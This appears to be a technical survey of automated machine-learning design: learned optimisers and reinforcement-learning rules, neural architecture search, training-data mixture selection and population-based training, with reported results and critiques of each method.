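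Celo2 can perform poorly when its learning rate is badly chosen. Choi and colleagues used it to train their image classifier at a constant learning rate of 0.001, more than 20 times the value that Moudgil and colleagues had found best for a larger image model. The classifier reached 15.9% accuracy, compared with 25.4% with untuned Adam.

### Learning rules for reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent acts in an environment, such as a game, and receives rewards. Nobody tells it which action was right, so its learning rule has to specify what the agent should predict and how rewards should change its behaviour. Human-designed rules usually have the agent predict its total future reward.

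In *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Oh et al. (2020) used an outer loop to choose both what an agent predicts and how it learns from those predictions. They trained the update rule only on toy environments, but it also worked to some extent on Atari games. Google DeepMind published a larger version, DiscoRL, in *Nature* in 2025 (described on the project page *disco rl*; Oh, Kemaev et al., 2025).

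A DiscoRL agent outputs the probabilities of its possible actions, together with extra predictions that have no fixed meaning. A second network, the meta-network, uses these outputs and the rewards to define the loss that the agent minimises. The meta-network starts with random weights, so the learning rule is random at first. Hundreds of agents train in parallel, each in its own environment but all with the same meta-network. The outer loop differentiates through their training and changes the meta-network to improve their performance. Some of the extra predictions came to indicate when large rewards were coming and how random the agent's choices would soon be.

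The version called Disco57 was meta-trained on 57 Atari games. *Paper Notes* (2026), a blog summary of the *Nature* article, reports that its interquartile mean score on Atari (the average of the middle half of the results) was 13.86, higher than those of earlier hand-designed rules. By convention, 0 on this scale is random play and 1 is a human player. Because the rule was trained on these same games, results on other environments are better evidence of how well it generalizes. Without further meta-training, Disco57 also performed well on ProcGen, the survival game Crafter and the complex dungeon game NetHack. Disco103, which was meta-trained on 103 environments, performed better still.

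DiscoRL also worked for agents with many more parameters than those used to discover it. However, its meta-network defines only the loss, which a conventional optimiser can still turn into weight changes. This result therefore doesn't show that a learned optimiser would scale equally well.

### Searching for a formula

An outer loop can also search for a short program instead of training a network. The best-known result is Lion, which Xiangning Chen and colleagues at Google published in 2023. Their search combined simple mathematical operations into update rules and kept those that trained small models well. After simplification, the result was

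θ_new = θ_old − η · sign(β₁m + (1 − β₁)g) − η · λ · θ_old

where g is the gradient and m is a running average of past gradients, which Lion updates with a second constant, β₂. Every weight moves by η in one direction or the other, apart from weight decay. Lion stores one average per weight, while AdamW stores two.

Ranganath points out that a formula like this is easier to analyse and implement than a neural network, but warns that a rule found on small tasks may not suit full-scale training. Lion has been used to train large models, but in the benchmark by Wen and colleagues it did worse than Muon and other human-designed, matrix-based optimisers.

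More recent searches start closer to existing optimisers. *Evolving Deep Learning Optimizers* (2025) represents a rule as a weighted combination of standard operations and evolves the weights. The best rule beat Adam on image tasks and, like Lion, used the signs of gradients. *CliffSearch* (2026) uses language models to rewrite update rules, starting from Muon, Adam and AdamW. Its runs lasted only three generations of eight candidates each, and in one run the original Adam performed best.

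*OPTScientist* (2026) restricts its language-model agents to a small programming language for optimisers, because free-form code often produces invalid or unstable rules. The agents can extend this language when it is too limited. One rule they found, RS-MR, consistently beat the Muon optimiser in the project's own tests while using almost as little memory.

Language models can also search for reinforcement-learning rules. In *Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models* (2026), the models wrote complete update rules that were competitive on a range of tasks. But *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (2025) found that short formulas become hard to search for when a rule has many inputs or needs a memory of earlier steps. A learned optimiser with 39 inputs per weight would be hard to replace with a short formula for this reason.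 DiscoRL avoids the difficulty by using a neural network instead of a readable formula.

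## Choosing the architecture automatically

Neural architecture search uses algorithms to choose a network's architecture. *Neural Architecture Search* (2018), a survey, divides these methods into three parts: a search space of possible designs, a strategy for picking which ones to try, and a way to estimate how good each one is.

The space is usually smaller than "all networks". Researchers search for a small building block, called a cell, and stack copies of it. Li and Talwalkar (2019), in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, describe a cell for language modelling with eight nodes, each of which applies one of four functions. If every node can take its input from the cell's input or from any earlier node, the number of possible cells is

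8! × 4⁸ ≈ 2.6 billion

### Reinforcement learning, weight sharing and DARTS

Barret Zoph and Quoc Le started the modern wave of this research in 2016 with reinforcement learning. A second network, the controller, writes out a design one choice at a time and assigns a probability to each option. The system trains the design, and its validation accuracy R serves as the reward. The controller's weights φ then change by

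φ_new = φ + κ · (R − b) · ∇ log p(design; φ)

where κ is a step size and b is the average of recent rewards. If recent designs averaged 90% and this one reached 92%, the choices that produced it become more likely.

Computing each reward requires training a network, and the first searches took thousands of GPU-days. *From Federated Learning to Federated Neural Architecture Search* (2020) reports that an early search on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images, took 22,400 GPU-days, or 61 years on one GPU. An evolutionary method took 27 GPU-days on the same dataset.

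Weight sharing, used in a 2018 method called ENAS, avoids training each design separately. One large network contains every candidate operation, and each training step activates a single design and updates only that design's weights. To estimate a design's quality, the search activates it with the current weights and measures its validation loss. According to Li and Talwalkar, the whole search takes about as much compute as fully training one architecture. The estimates are less reliable than those from separate training because the weights are trained for many designs at once.

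DARTS, short for differentiable architecture search, also uses one large network, but turns the choice into numbers that gradient descent can adjust. Instead of picking one of K operations, the network runs all of them and mixes the results:

output = p₁o₁(x) + p₂o₂(x) + … + p_K o_K(x), where p_k = e^(α_k) / (e^(α₁) + … + e^(α_K))

Training alternates between a step on the ordinary weights using training data and a step on the α values using validation data. At the end, DARTS keeps the operation with the largest share. For example, α values of 2, 1 and 0 give shares of 67%, 24% and 9%, so the final network keeps only the first operation and loses a third of the mixture evaluated during the search.

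### Random search did nearly as well

Li and Talwalkar tested whether these methods beat a simple baseline. They drew designs at random and stopped the poor ones early with ASHA, the asynchronous form of successive halving, using about as much compute as DARTS. On a standard text dataset, random search reached a perplexity (the exponential of the loss) of 56.4, against a published 56.3 for ENAS, a difference of 0.002 in loss. On CIFAR-10, its error was 2.85%, against 2.89% for ENAS, a difference of four test images out of 10,000.

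DARTS still did better than this baseline on both datasets. But when Li and Talwalkar combined random search with weight sharing, the combination roughly matched DARTS on images and set a new record on text. This suggests that much of the success came from the search space, which people had designed so that even a network picked at random would be decent. Li and Talwalkar also checked 12 papers that had introduced new search methods at major conferences since 2018, and found that none supplied everything needed to reproduce its results exactly.

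### Why pretraining did not adopt full search

Architecture search is rare for large language models because pretraining takes too much compute, according to *Jet-Nemotron* (Gu, Hu and colleagues, 2025). Meta trained Llama-3.1-70B on 15 trillion tokens, and nobody can repeat that for hundreds of designs. Weight sharing doesn't solve the problem, because the shared network has to hold every alternative in memory and still needs a long training run. Searching is practical for small models. For example, *Nemotron-Flash* (2025) describes a design found by search that beat all the 500-million-parameter baselines by at least 1.21% on commonsense reasoning. However, the best design for a small model may not be the best for a large one.

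Studies of scaling laws made part of the search seem unnecessary. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that a transformer's loss depends strongly on its number of parameters and only weakly on its shape. A model with 6 layers of width 4,288 came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 layers of width 1,600. If loss falls with compute to the power 0.05, closing a 3% gap takes about 80% more compute, so extreme shapes waste compute. For moderate shapes, a rough ratio of width to depth is good enough, and the Chinchilla rule gives the model size for a compute budget. Speed also matters when training time is limited. In *AlphaLab* (2026), language-model agents tuned small models under a 20-minute limit, and designs with 20 or more narrow layers did worse because they processed fewer tokens in that time.

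These rules cover the size and proportions of a standard transformer, but not which layers need full attention or how much computation each layer needs once the model is in use.

### Replacing blocks in a trained model

Architecture search became practical for large models when researchers began with an already trained model. Bercovich, Ronen and colleagues at NVIDIA took this approach in *Puzzle* (2024). Their main example is Llama-3.1-70B, which has 80 layers, each with an attention part and a feed-forward part. They allow six versions of the attention part and nine of the feed-forward part, ranging from keeping the original to removing it entirely. This gives 54 options per layer and 54⁸⁰, or about 10¹³⁸, possible models.

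Puzzle finds a good one without training whole candidates:

1. Train each replacement part on its own to reproduce the output of the original part. This takes at most (6 + 9) × 80 = 1,200 small training jobs, compared with 4,320 for every pairing.
2. Measure the running time and memory use of each part on the target hardware.
3. Insert one replacement at a time into the original model and measure how much the model's predictions get worse.
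4. Pick one option for every layer so that the total damage is as small as possible within the limits on memory and speed.
5. Train the assembled model to imitate the original, which is called distillation.

Step 4 is an integer programming problem, which standard software solves within seconds. Suppose halving layer 10 does 0.01 damage, halving layer 40 does 0.05, and each saves a millisecond. If the target requires saving one millisecond, the solver halves layer 10. If it requires saving two, the solver halves both layers, for a predicted damage of 0.06.

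The resulting model has 51 billion parameters, generates text 2.17 times as fast as the original and keeps 98.4% of its accuracy. Training used less than 50 billion tokens in total, about 0.3% of what Llama-3.1-70B had used.

But damage doesn't simply add up, because changing one layer alters the inputs of all later layers. In *Nemotron-Labs-3-Puzzle-75B-A9B*, Bercovich, Abramovich and colleagues (2026) therefore used three rounds to compress Nemotron-3-Super, a mixture-of-experts model, from 120.7 to 75.3 billion parameters. They distilled the model briefly after each round and measured the damage again before the next. The three rounds used 120 billion tokens of distillation, and the resulting model scored 0.57 points higher on average than one compressed in a single round. At a fixed speed of 100 tokens per second for each user, a server could produce about twice as much text as with the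 original model. The active expert capacity left in each layer ranged from 8.7% to 62.3% of the original, an allocation that people would be unlikely to find by hand.

A model can generate text faster without completing requests proportionally faster, because its answers may be longer. *Extending Puzzle for Mixture-of-Experts Reasoning Models with Application to GPT-OSS Acceleration* (Bercovich, Ailon and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B reduced to 88 billion parameters. The researchers removed a quarter of the model's experts and restricted 8 of its 18 full-attention layers to the most recent 8,192 tokens. On eight GPUs, throughput rose 1.63-fold for long texts and 1.22-fold for short ones. But the new model's answers were 9% longer at the highest reasoning effort and 57% longer at medium effort, so the number of completed requests rose at most 1.29-fold.

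The new model's average accuracy matched the original's, but only the new model had received the team's extra reinforcement learning. On AA-LCR, a test of reasoning over long documents, the new model scored 40.8% at the highest effort, compared with the original's 46.8%, even though the researchers had used that test to decide which attention layers to restrict.

### Changing the type of attention

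Full attention compares each new token with all earlier ones and stores data about each one in a cache. Linear attention keeps a summary of fixed size instead, which makes processing long texts much faster but can lose details. Gu and colleagues, also at NVIDIA, searched for a mixture of the two. They started from Qwen2.5-1.5B, an open model from Alibaba, and froze its feed-forward weights during the search.

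The researchers first used weight sharing to find out which layers need full attention. They gave each layer a linear alternative, activated random combinations during training, and then searched for the best combination. Only two or three full-attention layers were crucial for looking up facts in a text. The researchers then compared existing types of linear attention and designed a new one by hand. Finally, they tried nine combinations of its dimensions, all with the same cache size. The resulting models had between 1.62 and 1.98 billion parameters, but their speeds differed by only about 1%, so the search could add parameters with almost no loss of speed.

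Jet-Nemotron-2B keeps full attention in 2 of its 28 layers. The search took about 10,170 GPU-hours and the final training 8,160, so the search takes substantial compute even when it starts from a trained model. Gu and colleagues advertise a 47-fold speed-up over Qwen3-1.7B on texts of 64,000 tokens, but the speed-up over the model they started from is about 12-fold. Jet-Nemotron scored 59.6% on MMLU, while Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 56.7% after they trained it further on the same data, so the training data don't explain Jet-Nemotron's accuracy.

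| Original model | Derived model | Throughput gain | Accuracy, original → derived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 51 billion parameters | 2.17× | 98.4% retained |
| gpt-oss-120B | 88 billion | 1.22× to 1.63×, at most 1.29× per request | 58.2% → 58.7% (average, highest effort) |
| Nemotron-3-Super, 120.7 billion | 75.3 billion | about 2× | 71.9% → 70.7% (average) |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Jet-Nemotron-2B | about 12× at 64,000 tokens | 59.5% → 60.8% (MMLU) |

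All four results come from NVIDIA and concern the speed of finished models. Gu and colleagues accept that their designs may not be the best for training from scratch. But they argue that a design that fails in this setting is unlikely to succeed in full pretraining, so the method can at least rule out bad ideas.

### Architectures written by language models

The methods above choose from a list that people wrote, but a language model can write the code for a new layer. *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes ASI-Arch, a system that does this for linear attention, starting from an existing design called DeltaNet. In each cycle, one language model reads the results of earlier experiments and the three most relevant of about 150 notes on published research, then writes a new layer. The system trains it, and another model analyses the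 result. The score that guides the search averages the improvement in loss, the improvement on benchmarks and a language model's rating of the design.

ASI-Arch tested 1,773 designs at 20 million parameters, and 1,350 of them beat DeltaNet. The researchers retrained about 150 at 340 million parameters, where 105 beat the existing designs, and then trained five at 1.3 billion. All of this used about 20,000 GPU-hours. A language model traced 52% of the designs' components to the research notes and 38% to the system's own earlier experiments, and classified only 10% as original. Among the 105 best designs, the original share was 7%.

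Xu and colleagues found that the number of successful designs, meaning those above a fixed threshold, kept growing almost in proportion to the number of experiments. This count doesn't show whether the best design improved at the same rate. In *Agentic Neural Architecture Search* (2026), a language model found a strong design quickly but then stopped making progress. Ordinary architecture search did better with the rest of the budget, searching a space that the language model had built around its own design. The combined method beat published results on 11 of 17 small and medium-sized tasks. The researchers repeated six of the tasks with different seeds, and the ordinary search gave a significant gain on only three of them.

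### Larger models and equal tuning

ASI-Arch's gains shrank as the models grew, and the ranking of its designs changed. Compared with Gated DeltaNet, a stronger baseline, the largest reduction in training loss was 0.26 at 20 million parameters and 0.08 at 340 million. The design with the best benchmark score at 20 million parameters beat Gated DeltaNet by 4.1 points at that size and by 1.3 at 340 million. The design that scored best at 340 million had been only 0.4 points ahead of the baseline at 20 million.

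Some of the advantage remained at 1.3 billion parameters. The best design averaged 52.0% on 14 tests, compared with 51.0% for DeltaNet and 51.4% for Mamba2, a strong human design. But it was the best of five finalists, which averaged 51.6% as a group. Their mean gain over DeltaNet was 0.77 points on the tests used during the search and 0.29 on six new ones, which suggests the search had partly overfitted to the tests it used.

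The comparison also used the same settings for every design, which may have suited some designs better than others. Xu and colleagues give one peak learning rate, 0.0003, and report no separate tuning for individual designs. The formula that Romanyukov and colleagues fitted to very small models would suggest a rate roughly nine times as high for 20 million parameters and 1 billion tokens. That estimate is an extrapolation, and it may not apply to DeltaNet, which isn't an ordinary transformer. Still, if 0.0003 was too low, a design could beat DeltaNet just by learning faster from small steps, and tuning DeltaNet might remove part of the gap. A rate that was too low would also help explain why 76% of the designs beat the baseline.

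At 1.3 billion parameters, the five finalists also trained 18% to 32% more slowly than DeltaNet and used 42% to 99% more memory. In the same time on the same hardware, DeltaNet could have trained on 21% to 48% more tokens.

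## Choosing the training data automatically

Developers mostly choose training data by filtering documents with hand-written rules and setting the share of each source by judgement, a process that Calian and colleagues call laborious. Most of the techniques used to automate these choices, including small proxy models, fitted formulas and metagradients, come from hyperparameter search.

### Data choices as adjustable numbers

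A developer can tune how much text comes from each source, which documents to keep, their order, and how often they repeat.

Each source's share of the training data is already a continuous variable, but the shares aren't independent, because they must sum to one. *Data Mixing as Mixture Experiment* (2026) points out that when the number of training tokens is fixed, more code means less of something else, so no experiment can measure the effect of one source alone.

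DataRater makes the choice of single documents continuous by giving each one a weight between 0 and 1. A second network computes these weights from the text, so the outer loop tunes that network instead of millions of separate weights.

A developer can make the order of the training data adjustable by dividing training into stages and setting each data source's share separately for each stage. The survey *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (2026) calls mixtures that vary by stage "dynamic" and fixed ones "static".

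Repetition follows from the shares. If a run uses R tokens and source j contains N_j, training passes over that source p_j · R / N_j times, where p_j is its share. In a run of 1 trillion tokens, a source with 50 billion tokens and a share of 20% repeats four times. A limit of k passes is therefore a limit on the share:

p_j ≤ k · N_j / R

### Reweighting sources with DoReMi

Xie, Pham and colleagues (2023), in *DoReMi*, chose the shares by training two small models. The first, the reference model, trains normally on a starting mixture. The second, the proxy, trains while the algorithm shifts weight towards the sources on which it is furthest behind the reference. If ℓ_i(θ) is the proxy's loss on source i and r_i is the reference model's, the objective is

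min over θ, max over p, of the sum over i of p_i · (ℓ_i(θ) − r_i)

The term in brackets is the excess loss. Random strings have a high loss under both models and very easy text has a low loss under both, so neither gets much weight. The weight goes to text that the reference model has learned and the proxy hasn't.

At each step, the algorithm multiplies every share by e raised to that source's excess loss, then rescales the shares to sum to one. For example, three equal shares with excess losses of 0.5, 0.2 and 0 become 42.6%, 31.6% and 25.8%. The final mixture is the average of the shares over the whole run.

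DoReMi used two models with 280 million parameters to choose how much of each source to include in the training data for a model with 8 billion. Training the two small models took 8% as much compute as training the large one. The data came from The Pile, a public collection of 22 sources with hand-set shares. DoReMi's shares raised the large model's accuracy by 6.5 percentage points over the hand-set shares, and after 75,000 steps the model matched the accuracy that the hand-set shares gave after 200,000. The share of general web text rose from 11% to 61%.

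A larger proxy, with 1 billion parameters, gave more weight to a different collection of web text and did worse than the smaller one. The target's average loss was 1.54 with the larger proxy, 1.40 with the smaller proxy and 1.64 with the hand-set shares. Xie and colleagues suspect that their method of updating the shares works less well on larger proxies.

### Regression on three sources

Most later methods train many small models on different mixtures, fit a formula to the results and choose the mixture with the best predicted score. Suppose a developer has web text, code and scientific papers, and wants a low loss on two tests, one of general questions and one of programming. Four small runs give these invented results:

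| Mixture | Loss on questions | Loss on programming |
|---|---|---|
| Web text only | 0.600 | 1.300 |
| Code only | 1.300 | 0.600 |
| Papers only | 0.900 | 0.900 |
| One third each | 0.817 | 0.817 |

Data mixing laws, which Ye and colleagues introduced in 2024, predict the loss on each test from the shares. With w, c and s for the shares of web text, code and papers, a common version is

L = b + exp(a₁w + a₂c + a₃s)

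Each test has four constants, so four runs are just enough to determine them. Here the fitted formulas simplify to

L_questions = 0.5 + 0.1^w · 0.8^c · 0.4^s

L_programming = 0.5 + 0.8^w · 0.1^c · 0.4^s

The average is lowest with half web text and half code, which gives a predicted loss of 0.783 on both tests. None of the four runs used that mixture. A linear formula would miss it, because a linear formula always predicts that a single source is best, in this case papers alone, with a loss of 0.9.

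Suppose the full run uses 1 trillion tokens, only 50 billion tokens of code exist, and the developer allows four passes over them. Code can then make up at most 20% of the mixture. The best mixture becomes 53% web text, 20% code and 27% papers, with a predicted average loss of 0.829. The best mixture without this limit contained no papers, but here they partly compensate for the missing code.

Chen, Murray and colleagues (2026), in *Olmix*, saw the same effect on real data while choosing the mixture for the Olmo 3 models. When they allowed more repetition, the share of software-development text rose and that of literature fell. Because real scores are noisy, the researchers recommend at least 3(m + 1) runs for m sources, or 12 in this example.

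### RegMix

In *RegMix*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained 512 models of nominally 1 million parameters on 1 billion tokens each. They fitted decision trees to the results, used them to predict the loss for a large number of simulated data mixtures, and averaged the 100 mixtures with the lowest predicted loss. They chose to minimise the loss on The Pile's web text because it tracked benchmark scores most closely.

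RegMix compared data mixtures by training models with 1 billion parameters on 25 billion tokens. Its own mixture averaged 47.3% on 14 tests, against 45.1% for The Pile's hand-set shares and 46.8% for DoReMi's mixture. The search took about 2% of the compute of the final run, a tenth of what DoReMi needed. RegMix also beat the hand-set shares on models of up to 7 billion parameters.

But training on web text alone scored 46.8% with no search. In a second evaluation, averaged over five runs, RegMix scored 41.5% and web text alone 41.2%, with standard deviations of 0.2 and 0.3. RegMix's mixture was 87% web text, so most of its gain over the hand-set shares probably came from using much more web text.

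### Searching over clusters with CLIMB

RegMix needs labelled sources, which raw web text doesn't have, and it uses many of its runs on poor mixtures. Diao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *CLIMB*, a method from NVIDIA, address both problems:

1. Convert every document into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and group similar documents into 1,000 clusters.
2. Remove low-quality clusters and merge similar ones, which leaves about 20.
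3. Train 64 proxies on random mixtures and fit a predictor to their scores.
4. Train 32 more on mixtures that the predictor rates highly, refit it, and repeat with 16.

The proxies had 350 million parameters and the largest target had 1 billion. Both started from models that had already trained on 10 trillion tokens, and the target then trained on 40 billion more. It averaged 60.4% on six reasoning tests, compared with 59.4% when the data was chosen with RegMix, 59.2% with DoReMi and 57.9% at random.

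CLIMB chose its data mixture using validation questions from three of the six tests, which could have given it an unfair advantage on those three. Its average lead over RegMix was 1.2 points on them and 0.9 on the other three, so most of the gain extended to tests that weren't used to choose the mixture. Doubling the number of proxy runs added 0.7 points. Shrinking the proxy models to 62 million parameters lowered the score by only 0.3 points.

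### Scoring single documents with DataRater

A mixture treats all documents from a source alike. DataRater gives each document x a score φ(x), and its weight within a training batch is

weight(x) = e^φ(x) / (sum of e^φ over the batch)

In a batch of two documents with scores of 1 and 0, the weights are 73% and 27%. The outer loop uses metagradients to train the scoring network, so that training on the weighted batches reduces the loss on held-out text from the same dataset. Unlike metagradient descent on DataComp-small, which adjusted a separate number for every example, DataRater can also score documents it has never processed.

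Calian and colleagues used a scoring network with 50 million parameters and eight inner models with 400 million each. They differentiated through two training steps, and found that using up to eight steps made little difference. In the reward-model experiments by Driss and colleagues, by contrast, single-step metagradients did much worse than full ones. One possible reason is that DataRater mainly learns to spot obvious defects, such as wrong text encodings, scanning errors and long tables of numbers, and a few steps may be enough to show that these don't help.

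After meta-training, DataRater works as a filter that drops the lowest-scoring documents in each batch. In tests on 50-million-parameter models, the best share to drop was 75% for The Pile, 50% for a lightly filtered web dataset, and 10% for C4, a version of that dataset that people had already filtered with strict rules. The same shares were best for models of up to 1 billion parameters.

At 1 billion parameters, filtering with DataRater reduced the compute needed to match training on unfiltered data by up to 46.6%, even after counting the compute used for scoring. The gains were minor on C4, which already has a good hand-made filter. Meta-training took 58.4% as much compute as one 1-billion-parameter run, so even the largest saving would take two runs of that size to make up for it.

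| Method | Proxy → target (parameters) | Compute for the search | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| DoReMi | 280 million → 8 billion | 8% of the target run | 6.5 points over hand-set shares |
| RegMix | 1 million → 1 billion | about 2% of the target run | 2.2 points over hand-set shares |
| CLIMB | 350 million → 1 billion | 112 proxy runs | 2.5 points over random selection |
| DataRater | 400 million → 1 billion | 58% of the target run | up to 46.6% less compute than unfiltered data |

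### Comparisons under one budget

These gains come from different datasets and baselines, so they don't show which method is best. For Olmix, Chen and colleagues compared several regression methods on the same 128 proxy runs, which used mixtures of 24 topics of web text. The log-linear formula from the three-source example gave the best 1-billion-parameter model, as scored on 52 tasks. A power-law formula predicted unseen mixtures better than the log-linear one with only 25 runs, and RegMix's decision trees still fitted poorly with 118 runs. Earlier papers had used between 4 and 512 runs, which may explain why each recommended a different formula.

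In the newest comparison, *LinMix* (October 2026) tested an even simpler formula, plain linear regression, against RegMix and Olmix on 1-billion-parameter models. Linear regression did as well or better with 24 sources and clearly better with 288. LinMix minimised a single validation loss, and for a single loss the log-linear formula, like the linear one, predicts that one source is best. The log-linear formula's curvature matters when different sources are best for different tests, as in the worked example.

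Other methods get more information from each proxy. *RegMix-D* (2026) uses each proxy's whole loss curve and changes the mixture at five points during training. With 128 proxies, it beat RegMix with 512. The better of its two versions also used the target model's loss to choose each new mixture. *FastMix* (2026) adjusts the mixture by gradient descent on a single proxy. In its tests, RegMix's search took 720.5 GPU-hours and CLIMB's took 71.9, and FastMix found a better mixture in far less time than either. These comparisons all come from the papers that introduced the methods, and none covers every method.

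### When the sources change

Teams keep adding, removing and cleaning datasets during development, and each change can make the old mixture out of date. Olmix can reuse most of the old mixture. Suppose three sources have shares of 25%, 25% and 50%, and the team adds a fourth. The search treats the old three as one source and tunes only the split between them and the new one. If the new source gets 60%, the old three share the rest in the same proportions as before, getting 10%, 10% and 20%.

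Chen and colleagues tested this on five updates that ended with 64 sources. Searching from scratch each time took 832 proxy runs and improved the average score by 12.2% over the natural mixture, in which each source's share is proportional to its size. Reusing all the unaffected ratios took 216 runs and gave an 11.6% improvement. Retuning some of them took 272 runs and gave 12.0%.

The compromise helps when old and new sources affect the same skills. After adding a large collection of code, for example, it makes sense to also retune the share of web pages about software. The best mixture from this method matched the natural mixture's final score in about a third of the training steps. With compute estimated as parameters times tokens, the 272 proxy runs used about 24% as much as the target run, so the search saved more compute than it used.

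### Mixtures that shift with scale and repetition

RegMix assumes that the ranking of mixtures does not change as models and datasets grow. *Domain2Vec* (2025) supports this, finding almost the same ranking at 83 million and 1.6 billion parameters. In robotics, *ProMix* (2026) spent 11 GPU-hours searching for a mixture with a 15-million-parameter proxy, and the result still beat equal shares on a 7-billion-parameter model. *MergeMix* (2026) used an 8-billion-parameter model to find a mixture for the later part of pretraining, and it beat a hand-tuned one at 16 billion parameters.

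A mixture chosen using small models can work well for a larger model without being the best one for it, though. *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws* (2026) used small runs to predict how the best mixture would change with scale. For a model with 700 million parameters, the predicted mixture beat the one that was best at 200 million. Li, Gu and Zhang (2026), in *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization*, also include model size in their formula. They fitted it on mixture-of-experts models with up to 7 billion parameters and tested it at 55 billion, of which 1.2 billion were active for each token. Compared with earlier methods, it halved the compute needed for the search and improved benchmark scores by up to 3%.

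These results are compatible with Domain2Vec's. Domain2Vec compared only six mixtures of two sources, in steps of 20 percentage points, so the best share could move by several points without changing how the six mixtures rank.

Repeating a small dataset causes a larger shift in its best share of the training mix. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) mixed a small collection of music data into general pretraining. In runs below 30 billion tokens, a share of 10% was best. By about 50 billion, the model had begun to overfit the repeated music data, and at 200 billion the best share was 2% to 5%. Ten percent of 50 billion is 5 billion tokens, and 2% to 5% of 200 billion is 4 to 10 billion, so the useful amount of music data seems to have stayed roughly constant.

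A short proxy run can miss this problem because it may never repeat the small source. Olmix therefore limits repetition when it chooses the final mixture. With a limit of four passes, restricting only the final mixture worked better than also restricting the proxy runs, probably because unrestricted proxies cover a wider range of mixtures.

### Proxy rankings that reverse

Very small proxies can be unreliable. In the Olmix experiments, the rank correlation with 1-billion-parameter models was about 0.89 for proxies with 30 million parameters but only 0.73 for those with 1 million. RegMix had reported 0.97 using models described as having 1 million parameters, but Chen and colleagues found from its public code that the models had closer to 15 million.

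They also found that the mixture with the best predicted score wasn't the best choice for the target. Adding a penalty for moving away from the natural mixture improved the 1-billion-parameter model, even though it worsened the predicted score. Without the penalty, the search had partly fitted noise and peculiarities of the small models.

The learning rate can change the ranking too. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, trained a 125-million-parameter model on two versions of a web dataset, one with more duplicates removed. A slight increase in the learning rate reversed which version was better. They explain this with an approximation for one training step, which changes the validation loss by

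−η · (g_val · g) + (η²/2) · gᵀHg

where g is the training gradient, g_val is the validation gradient and H describes the curvature of the validation loss. Suppose dataset A has an alignment g_val · g of 1.0 and a curvature term gᵀHg of 300, while dataset B has 0.8 and 100. A reduces the loss more when η is below 0.002, and B does above it.

A developer would normally tune the learning rate for the chosen dataset, so a small proxy model should predict results after tuning. Wang and colleagues compared 23 datasets, tuning the larger models separately for each one. When the small models used standard learning rates, the rank correlation between their results and those of the larger models was below 0.75. With rates 10 to 100 times lower, it rose above 0.92, even though small models train badly at such rates. The experiments stopped at 1 billion parameters. They also never repeated data, so they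 don't show whether lower rates help when repetition matters.

### The score decides what counts as good data

Domain2Vec found that the ranking of data mixtures varied greatly with the validation set but hardly changed with model size. A search can therefore find a mixture that does very well on its validation set but is poorly suited to the model's intended use. RegMix minimised the loss on web text and chose a mixture with no GitHub code or mathematics, which would be a poor choice for a programming assistant. DataRater took its held-out text from the same dataset as its training text, so material missing from that dataset could not affect the scores.

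Benchmarks also have problems. Liu and colleagues left two well-known tests out of their analysis because 1-billion-parameter models scored close to chance on one, MMLU, and near zero on the other, the mathematics test GSM8K. Olmix avoids this problem by measuring how much probability a model assigns to the correct answer, which can improve before the model gets any questions right. But it averages 52 tasks equally and counts each programming language as its own task. Splitting a test into more parts would give the skill it measures more influence on the mixture, even if nobody had decided that the skill mattered more.

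## Adjusting settings during training and after deployment

A search that returns one fixed value can miss the best setting, because that setting may change during the run. Take the loss x²/2 again, and suppose that each gradient is x plus random noise with variance σ². After a step of size h, the expected value of x² is

(1 − h)² · x² + h² · σ²

which is smallest at

h = x² / (x² + σ²)

With σ² = 1, the best step size is 0.99 at x = 10, 0.5 at x = 1 and 0.01 at x = 0.1. The gradient goes from mostly signal to mostly noise as x approaches the minimum, so it makes sense to lower the learning rate over time.

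If the minimum drifts by a random amount with variance q before every step, the best step size settles at a positive value instead of falling towards zero. This value is about 0.095 for q = 0.01 and 0.62 for q = 1. A model that keeps learning after deployment needs a step size that suits how fast its data changes, which may not be known beforehand.

### Copying the better runs

Population-based training (PBT) adjusts settings within the time of a single run. Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017), in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*, train several models in parallel with different settings and regularly repeat four steps:

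1. Score every model on validation data.
2. Replace the weights and settings of a low-ranking model with those of a better one.
3. Change the copied settings slightly, for example by multiplying each by 0.8 or 1.2.
4. Continue training.

The result is a schedule, because the final model's ancestors trained under different settings at different times. In a toy example from the paper, the score is 1.2 − a² − b², and training starts at a = b = 0.9. Under one setting, training can shrink only a, and under the other, only b. A run that keeps one setting throughout can score at most 1.2 − 0.81 = 0.39, but a run that switches between them can reach 1.2.

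Jaderberg and colleagues called population based training (PBT) "inherently greedy", because it selects for the current score rather than the final one. As with early stopping, this makes the learning rate hard to tune, because lowering it improves the score at once but slows later progress. Dalibard and Jaderberg (2021), in *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training*, tuned the learning rate of an ImageNet classifier with 50 parallel runs. PBT lowered the rate almost from the start, and its schedules gave an accuracy of 71.7%, against 76.6% for a hand-tuned schedule. Their remedy splits the population into groups. One group still maximises current accuracy, while the others are scored by how fast their weights improve under the first group's settings. This reached 76.5%, so the 50 runs only matched the existing hand-tuned schedule.

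Doulazmi, Lehuger and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple-Frequencies Population-Based Training*, found the same weakness in simulated robots that learn to move. They trained 32 agents at a time and tuned two settings. After 50 million steps, PBT was mostly level with random search or ahead of it. After a billion steps it was behind on four of the five robots:

| Robot | Random search | PBT | Several frequencies |
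|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 17,713 | 16,171 | 23,793 |
| Hopper | 2,498 | 2,519 | 2,819 |
| Ant | 9,050 | 7,900 | 9,654 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,503 | 5,143 | 5,837 |
| Walker2D | 7,005 | 3,870 | 9,545 |

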